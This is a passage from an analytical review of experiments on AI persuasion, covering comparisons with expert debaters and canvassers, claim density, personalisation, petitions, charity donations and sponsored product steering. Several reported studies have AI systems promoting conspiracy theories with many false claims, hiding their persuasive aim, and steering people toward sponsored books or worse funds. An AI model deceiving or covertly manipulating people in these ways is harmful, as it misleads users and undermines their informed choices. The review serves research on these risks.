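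The experiment had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so the 1.0 pp also includes anything they gained from a second attempt and further research. The 13 who didn't return may have been less keen or less successful. Both points suggest that the tool itself added little. But eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over nine years, and chess players have had decades to study with computers. The experiment shows that debaters can't quickly copy what the AI does, but it is weak evidence about what persuaders who trained with AI from the start could achieve.

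### Whether any individual matched the AI

Group averages could hide individuals who were more persuasive than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 lay people and debaters in the first two studies. The 43 coached debaters each had two estimates, one from before coaching and one from after, which brought the total to 318. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI in those studies.

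How the researchers made these estimates affects what they mean. Each person held only about eight to 25 conversations, so their raw average depends heavily on which persuadees they happened to meet. The usual remedy is to pull each raw average towards the average of the person's group. In its simplest form:

*estimate = group average + w × (raw average − group average)*

*w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)*

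Here τ is how much persuaders in the group truly differ from each other, σ is how much results vary between one persuader's conversations, and n is the number of conversations. The weight w is close to 1 when there is plenty of data and close to 0 when most of the variation looks like chance.

In these experiments, estimates for individual persuaders were probably pulled very strongly toward their group's average. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the groups, they found a typical true difference between persuaders of only 0.7 pp. If individual conversations varied by 20 points (an invented but plausible figure) and a debater held 25 of them, w would be about 0.03. A debater whose raw average was 10 points above the group's would then receive an estimate only 0.3 points above it. The real estimates look similar, with the best coached debater at 9.9 pp and the coached group's average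 at 9.7. The absence of any estimate above the AI's therefore follows almost directly from the finding that persuaders within a group differ very little.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without pulling the estimates together. Three of the 318 estimates were then higher than the AI's at the 5% significance level. About 16 would have passed that test by luck if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI, so three is no evidence that anyone was more persuasive. They also calculated that a new persuader drawn from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI. That calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve, and this assumption itself makes extreme outliers very rare. One exceptional person among the 275 could easily have gone unnoticed after 20 conversations, but the data rule out that such people were common, even among world-class debaters.

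### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees to re-rate the stances they had discussed. The conversations had typically taken place ten months earlier for the lay people and debaters, and five months earlier for the canvassers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

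The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so they were free to choose when to hold it and what to report. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. The researchers did limit their choices by reusing the preregistered statistical models and changing only the outcome. Someone hoping to show that AI is persuasive would also have had little reason to look for such a large drop.

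Other experiments have found slower decay over shorter periods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the video each kept a little over half of their effect after five weeks. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Conspiracy beliefs may be a special case, because a person who learns that a specific claim is false has little reason to return to it, whereas people keep hearing arguments about immigration or the monarchy. It is also possible that most of the fading happens after the first couple of months, a period few researchers have studied.

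For a campaign, this means that a conversation just before the vote would influence the result far more than the same conversation months earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk with an AI many times, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

The canvassers' result isn't a good measure of canvassing either. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers partly because earlier field experiments had found that long personal conversations could change political attitudes durably. A typed 14-minute exchange may lack whatever made those changes last.

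### Whether the design favoured the AI

The experiments took place entirely in text, which suits language models better than canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech or in person, where rapport and a persuader's standing can count for more, but they cite two reasons to doubt that the difference would be large. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in another study, adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. However, the first finding concerns one-way messages, the second tests a single element of a good conversation, and neither compares the same expert in person and in a chat window. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o was only 65% as persuasive as a human speaker, which suggests that voice could matter, although that model dates from 2024.

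The researchers also concede that although the AI was more persuasive than strangers, it might not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. A family doctor who recommends a vaccine has built trust with the patient over years, which a debater could not have done by practicing on the platform. This objection is much weaker for campaign texts or arguments on public forums, where the parties often don't know each other.

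Participants were paid for these conversations, which may make the results harder to apply in everyday settings. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), notes that the conversations took about 14 minutes and argues that people outside a study can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems can't make anyone listen to a debate, even if they can win it. Simon also considers getting attention the hard part. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that such long, attentive conversations would be hard to reproduce where nobody is paying for them.

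This objection applies mainly to the size of the effects. The researchers paid persuadees the same whether their partner was human or AI, so payment alone doesn't explain why the AI did better. But payment does remove a stage at which people may have the advantage. A canvasser first has to get a stranger to stop and talk, and someone who has had 10,000 conversations has had a lot of practice at that. In the experiment, every persuadee had agreed to talk before the conversation began.

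The rules about typing raise the most serious doubt about the comparison. Human persuaders could not copy and paste, and they could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message during their own turn. Hackenburg and colleagues say a clean comparison required some restrictions of this kind. But debaters who had spent eight paid hours on research had to retype anything they wanted to use from it, while a real campaigner would keep a file of prepared answers.

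When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Anything that slowed the debaters could therefore have enlarged the lead, but nobody has measured by how much. In the earlier test of written messages by Hackenburg and colleagues, political consultants could compose their texts in advance, and GPT-4 roughly matched them on the left-leaning messages, which were the fairer comparison. This is only weak evidence about the effect of speed, because GPT-4 was a much older model and the test used single messages rather than conversations. A direct test would let debaters paste from their own notes, with some other safeguard against AI-written text.

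Many kinds of expert were also missing, including salespeople, negotiators and politicians, whose skills are difficult to fit into this format. A salesperson may return to the same customer for months. Negotiators can change what they are offering, while the persuaders here could only argue for a fixed stance. Politicians speak to people who already have an opinion of them. Hackenburg and colleagues narrowed their conclusion when they revised the paper in November 2026. The June version concluded that AI was more capable than the most expert humans they "could recruit". The revised version limits the claim to text-based conversation and to the experts they "tested".

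## Speed, volume and accuracy of what the AI says

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds over each one. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Over a conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words, while the debaters, even after coaching, wrote fewer than 300.

A persuader's throughput is the rate at which they produce written content, which depends on message length and reply time. Higher throughput allows a higher claim density, which here means the total number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, rather than the number per word. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the AI won because its throughput let it make far more claims than a person could.

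### The AI at human speed

To test this, the researchers ran a slowed-down AI alongside the normal one and the coached debaters, and randomly assigned persuadees between them. Software held back each of the slowed AI's messages for a varying time that averaged 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because the models only loosely followed instructions to write about 51 words. Some kept overshooting and others kept undershooting. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

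*new target = (51 − p × average length so far) ÷ (1 − p)*

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. A model that had averaged 57 words by the halfway point would get a target of 45. The final average was 55 words, close to the debaters' own.

The slowed AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the normal AI (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The normal AI had led the coached debaters by 4.1 pp, but the slowed AI's lead was 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6), which rules out a lead of 2 pp for either side. Persuadees exchanged about as many messages with the slowed AI as with the normal one, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

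The test changed several things at once. The slowed AI's messages were shorter and came later, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like. No condition had long messages arriving slowly or short ones arriving at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and volume. Persuadees' other ratings suggest that volume mattered. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only 6 to 7 points. If the wait had simply irritated people, enjoyment should have fallen most.

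### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, plotting each group's average number of claims against its persuasive effect. A line fitted to these points accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), and groups that made more claims were nearly always more persuasive. The pattern was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

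The 89% figure applies to group averages, not to whether a particular person changes their mind. The researchers also measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling adds the same amount. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp for each halving. At that rate, going from 5 claims to 10 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40.

A correlation across 13 groups also cannot show that the claims caused the effect. Someone who knows a subject well will make more claims about it, but will probably also choose better ones and answer objections more convincingly. Two further checks support the idea that the claims caused the effect. The number of claims was more strongly associated with the effect than the number of words was, and once the researchers accounted for claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a person made no significant difference.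 Neither check rules out the possibility that the effect came from some other quality that tends to accompany a large number of claims.

In the same data, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, even though they made fewer than five claims per conversation and the AI made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have been three or four points ahead. The debaters may have picked stronger claims, or tailored them more closely to what the other person had said. Claim density probably explains much of the normal AI's lead, but champion debaters seem to persuade more with each claim.

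It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That would be closer to manipulation, because they would be responding to the number of arguments without weighing them.

### Model size, training and prompts

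*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, gives stronger evidence about causes because the researchers randomly varied the AI that people talked to. They tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The table shows how much each change to the AI added to its persuasive effect and how the share of its claims that were accurate changed.

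| Change to the AI | Gain in effect (pp) | Change in accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | 1.6 | Higher, if post-training is the same |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model added to companies' own models | 0.6 | – |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
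| Prompt to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Personal information about the persuadee | 0.4 | – |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points. That is more than the estimated gain from giving a leading model of early 2025 a hundred times more computation (3.2 points). The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

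The reward model was a second AI that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to companies that can afford the largest models.

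The changes that made the AI more persuasive generally also led it to make more claims. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to give facts and evidence raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the randomised conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. Both shares are lower than the R² of 0.89, so other causes could explain more of the variation than that figure suggests. An instruction to give facts may also change an AI's tone, so even random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims themselves.

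Telling the AI to use certain well-known psychological techniques made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. These techniques included moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on stories and attentive questions. AI may be bad at these techniques, but people didn't gain from similar ones either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

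### How much personal data adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that personalisation added an average of 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp. Many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person, and the researchers tested three ways to do this. The first was to put the person's opinion, and their reasons for it, into the AI's prompt. The second was to train models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details. The third was to build a reward model that used the same data. No method added more than 1 pp in any of the experiments.

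The debates run by Salvi and colleagues left open whether personal data help an AI persuade people at all. The British experiments, which were many times larger, largely settle the question. Personal data do help in political conversation, but they account for only about a twentieth of the total effect.

The result applies to information that the AI has before the conversation starts. Even without it, the AI can tailor its replies to the objections the person writes. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested an additional form of tailoring on Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI that responded to each person's specific claim reduced their confidence in that claim, and tailoring the arguments to their values made no significant difference. Neither study tested an assistant that someone had used for months, which might have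 far more useful information than age, party and a few sentences of opinion.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness

In the British experiments, an AI fact-checker with web access rated 81% of the AI's 466,769 claims accurate, and its scores correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). But the changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

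*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests that false claims are a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict the persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive heavier fabrication could be.

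People in these conversations seem to provide little check on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Persuadees' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (an R² of 0.89 against 0.75), which suggests that false claims helped to persuade people.

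The people being persuaded gave only one overall rating at the end, so the test doesn't show how well they would have judged individual claims or what they would have found by looking them up. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people became more resistant after Claude argued against answers they were confident about. But people need to know the right answer to notice a wrong one, and few know the statistics behind a debate about pensions.

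### Reducing and creating conspiracy beliefs

Well-chosen evidence from an AI can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person's theory. Belief fell by about 20%, the result that Linch cites. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer theories, and Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that it also works while a theory is still emerging.

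*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the 2024 paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the paper and its analysis code applied different rules for screening participants, and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating them when it published the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The 20% figure is therefore provisional, but there is good reason to believe the effect is real.

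The same kind of conversation can also create false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and the share of the AI's claims that were false when it promoted a theory.

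| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These are raw changes without a control group, though earlier experiments with the same method found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and about as effectively. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

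Arguing for the truth had some advantages. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people also believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, this correction came immediately, along with an admission that the AI had misled them, and people outside an experiment may never get either.

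People were also cautious about spreading the AI's claims. In mock social media posts, arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory from Claude and Grok each raised that share by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

Accuracy may matter as well as volume. GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims per conversation whether or not it was told to use only accurate ones, but the instruction made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In 15% of the conversations with the instruction, it didn't really argue for the theory. When it did, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

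The difference probably comes from the subject. True facts support both sides of a question such as whether to raise the pension age, so a persuader has little need to invent any. But about 91% of the conspiracy theories that participants named were false, and a persuader that can't make up evidence for a false theory has much less to work with. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find little wrong.

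### What people learn from the conversation

If AI persuades mainly by providing information, people might come away better informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested this with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of these subjects using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

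The gains were similar, but the data don't quite show that they were equal. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the chatbot's gain was 0.02 larger than the search engine's, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less helpful than the search engine to 50% more helpful. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result from two American experiments, in which ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.

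In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to agree with the user. Neither instruction reduced what people learned. But the persuasive version didn't change people's views more than the ordinary one did, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people learn less from a chatbot that succeeds in persuading them. Participants also had a research task and could steer the conversation with their own questions, whereas a persuader chooses which facts to bring up.

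People's sense of how much they have learned is a poor guide to how well informed they are. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* describes an experiment in which people who used GPT-4o to find news reported learning more than people who used Google News, but were worse at recognising misinformation. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that false claims make people feel they have learned something. Testing the accuracy of individual statements also doesn't measure what the AI left out.

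### Confidence, warmth and arguing back

AI might also persuade through its choice of words. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude used maximisers (words such as "completely") more often than people did, which helped to explain its lead over them. This does not explain the AI's lead in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where it used fewer maximisers and fewer words such as "very" than the human persuaders. The AI also hedged less than they did, but adjusting for all these differences did not reduce its lead.

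Warmth is harder to rule out. In research described in UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), people found conversations with GPT-4 more pleasant than those with human persuaders, and GPT-4 agreed with them more often. But it also wrote eight sentences for every two from a person, made more arguments and gave practical help, such as recommending vegan brands. Any of these could have made it more persuasive. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the debunking conversation, and most still reduced conspiracy beliefs. In the throughput experiment, persuadees felt less understood by the slowed AI, so warmth may have contributed to the normal AI's lead. However, slowing the AI lowered ratings of its arguments more than it lowered how understood people felt.

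People may also behave differently when they think they are talking with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All the replies came from a language model, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't hold a real opinion, so participants apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

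This might explain part of the throughput experiment's result. Slowing the AI made it seem more human, which could have led people to argue back more, so fewer claims may not be the only reason it became less persuasive. It can't be the whole explanation, because claim density also predicted which human persuaders did best. Tomaino's finding conflicts with the COVID-19 study by Ballot and colleagues, in which people changed their minds less when they believed they were talking with an AI, perhaps because they care more about health than about the best time to exercise.

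Long, instant replies could also discourage people from arguing back by giving them too much to answer. Psychologists generally expect opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but the study had no human persuader for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people after five to ten months and found that the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed its audience, because so little of either effect was left to compare.

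## Persuading people to act

Most of the experiments described so far measured what people said they thought after a conversation. Moving a slider to report an opinion takes almost no effort, while signing a petition, giving money or voting takes time, money or a willingness to be named. People also never act on many of their opinions. For example, someone can think highly of a charity all their life without donating to it.

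A change of opinion is therefore weak evidence of a change in action. Suppose one AI talks with 100 opponents of a policy and raises their average support from 20 to 35. They still oppose the policy, so probably none of them will sign a petition for it. Another AI talks with 100 supporters. Their average support stays at 90, but 20 more of them sign. An experiment that measured only opinions would rank the first AI well ahead, although only the second increased signatures. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental habits, similarly notes that the effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour found in earlier research on persuasive chatbots are not interchangeable.

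### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Software assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system and the welfare of pigs. Most people then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth had a control conversation on a neutral subject such as recycling.

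Afterwards, the researchers asked each person whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could open the petition on a separate website, where they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and click to sign. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed. The signatures went to the real campaigns.

The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports the second increase as a rise from about 21% to about 40%. The researchers had also changed two of the petitions and written new prompts aimed at action, so the larger second result doesn't show that AI systems improved in those six months.

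The experiments measured several other actions, all of which benefited the organisation behind the petition.

| Action | Cost to the participant | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money raised in the study with the organisation, not switching it to another charity | None | +11.3 pp of people |
| Directing 25p of the researchers' money to the organisation | None | +6.1 pp of people |
| Donating from a bonus of 50p to £4 | Their own money | +4.9 pp of the bonus, about 8p |
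| Clicking up to 100 times to earn it 3p per click | Effort | +2.3 clicks, about 7p |

The AI seems to have had less influence when an action required more of people, although the effects can't be compared exactly because they were measured in different units. The effect on clicking depended partly on one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer significant without it.

These experiments had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared the AI's effects with those from earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, some of which used face-to-face canvassers. The AI's effects were comparable and often larger. This doesn't show that an AI would collect more signatures than a person doing the same job, because canvassers in the street must also get people to stop.

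### Why opinion change did not predict signing

In both experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured support for the petitions before and after the conversations, so they could check whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the effects rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

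Neither correlation was statistically significant, but there were too few data points to rule out a moderate relationship. The standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than others.

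Prompting the AI to provide facts and evidence about the issue, an approach that produces high claim density and seems to drive opinion change, was no better than other strategies at getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the mixture. In the second experiment, it was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with a strategy's effect on opinions (0.85) but not significantly with its effect on signing (−0.16).

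Even the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 pp, so information still had a substantial effect. The most effective strategy, at 23.7 pp, let the AI choose freely among all the techniques. The next most effective were helping people make a specific plan for when and how they would act (21.2 pp) and leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge (20.6 pp). Other prompts told the AI to stir up moral outrage or to have people imagine regretting doing nothing. Some of these techniques are closer to manipulation than listing facts is, particularly when the AI also hides its aim.

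The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but it increased signing mainly among those who had. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, but it offers a simple explanation for the weak correlation. Supporters don't need more facts about child poverty and may only need to be asked when the form is one click away. Much of the AI's effect therefore came from mobilising existing supporters, and a campaign could use it to gain thousands of signatures without changing any opponents' minds.

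AI systems' advantage over people in changing opinions may not extend to getting people to act. Much of that advantage seems to come from the amount of information the systems provide, which matters less for persuading people to act. Settling the question requires an experiment that directly compares how well AI systems and people persuade others to take an action.

### Raising money for charity

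Hackenburg and colleagues ran such an experiment as the last part of their comparison with experts. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the same fundraising firm as before, and chose a cause the firm knew well: Save the Children, for which it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. This differs from giving facts about the issue, which was the weakest strategy for winning signatures.

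After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each persuadee could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Each percentage point in the effects below is therefore an average of one extra penny donated per person.

| Persuader | Effect on donations (pp of the £1 bonus) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI's lead | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

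The AI persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did, and those who donated gave about 13p more. This is the best evidence so far that AI can outperform professionals at getting people to act, as well as at changing their opinions.

It is less clear why the AI did better. The people being persuaded rated it higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The differences were largest for making a plan to give and building up commitment, not for the facts about impact that the prompt had asked for. But people who have just been generous may rate their partner highly on everything. The experiment also had no slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether speed and volume mattered as much here as they did for opinions.

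The AI increased donations over the control group by about 3.2 times as much as canvassers did (21.3p against 6.6p). News reports have turned this into the claim that AI raises three times as much as professional fundraisers, but the ratio covers only the extra money, not the total. If people in the control group gave 30p on average (an invented figure), those who talked with the AI would have given about 51p, only 1.4 times the 37p or so from those who talked with a canvasser. The 3.2 ratio is also imprecise, like the ratio in the follow-up on opinions. With the AI's lead over canvassers fixed at 14.7p, the ratio would be about 2.3 if the canvasser effect were at the top of its interval and nearly 11 if it were at the bottom.

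A £1 stake makes the outcome more meaningful than a rating, because donors gave up money they could have kept. But they could lose no more than £1, and they had received that money as a bonus in the same study. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money. Someone who gives 50p after a pleasant chat may react very differently to a request for £10 a month.

The £1 limit also makes the experiment a poor model of commercial fundraising. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost the researchers about £23 and raised less than 7p more than a neutral chat. Canvassing only makes financial sense if some conversations lead to much larger gifts, which the limit made impossible. The experiment therefore could not detect whether canvassers are especially good at finding and persuading the few people who will give a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that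 the results may differ for large or recurring donations.

People in this experiment were not told they were talking with an AI. A charity that disclosed this might also raise less money, since YouGov's *Bots for good?* reports that 59% of UK adults oppose donation appeals personalised by AI.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the persuadees who returned a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The AI's remaining lead was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. Fading matters less for an action than for an opinion, because Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor later changes their mind. But the fading suggests that one conversation is unlikely to turn people into regular givers, who are worth far more to a charity than a single 50p donation.

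### Choosing books and investments

Commercial persuasion often means steering people who have already decided to buy something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, and others chatted with one of five leading AI models.

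| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

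Random choice would have led to a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Chatting by itself made little difference, but instructing the AI to promote certain books nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. The drop of 5.7 percentage points with labels and a warning was not statistically significant. The detection score is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

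The chatbots rarely made things up. They mostly praised the sponsored books, and added caveats to the other books or described those in a few flat words. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the alternatives.

Participants then chose whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people the chatbot had steered kept their book about as often as everyone else. But the result could equally mean that many participants didn't care much which book they had picked, and so were easy to redirect, since about two-thirds preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The persuasive chatbots changed which book people chose, but did not make them more willing to give up money for it. By contrast,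 in an experiment described in ProMarket, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI spent more without getting better products.

The book experiment compared chatbots with a search engine, not a human seller, so it doesn't show whether a bookshop assistant on commission could also have sold a sponsored book to 61% of customers.

Other experiments do compare AI with people. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a fraudster wins the target's trust before exploiting it. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked.

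Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds for a small real payout. One fund always paid more for the same investment, but the mix of fees made it hard to tell which. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Others first consulted an adviser promoting either the better or the worse fund. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

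| Adviser | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| People who said they worked as financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| AI chatbot | 88.6% | 34.8% |

The chatbot clearly had more influence than ordinary participants in both directions. Its lead over the self-described professionals is uncertain, partly because only 200 investors consulted a professional. The 6.4-point difference was borderline significant, and the 3.6-point difference was not significant. Greubel and colleagues also ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the investors may have differed somewhat between groups.

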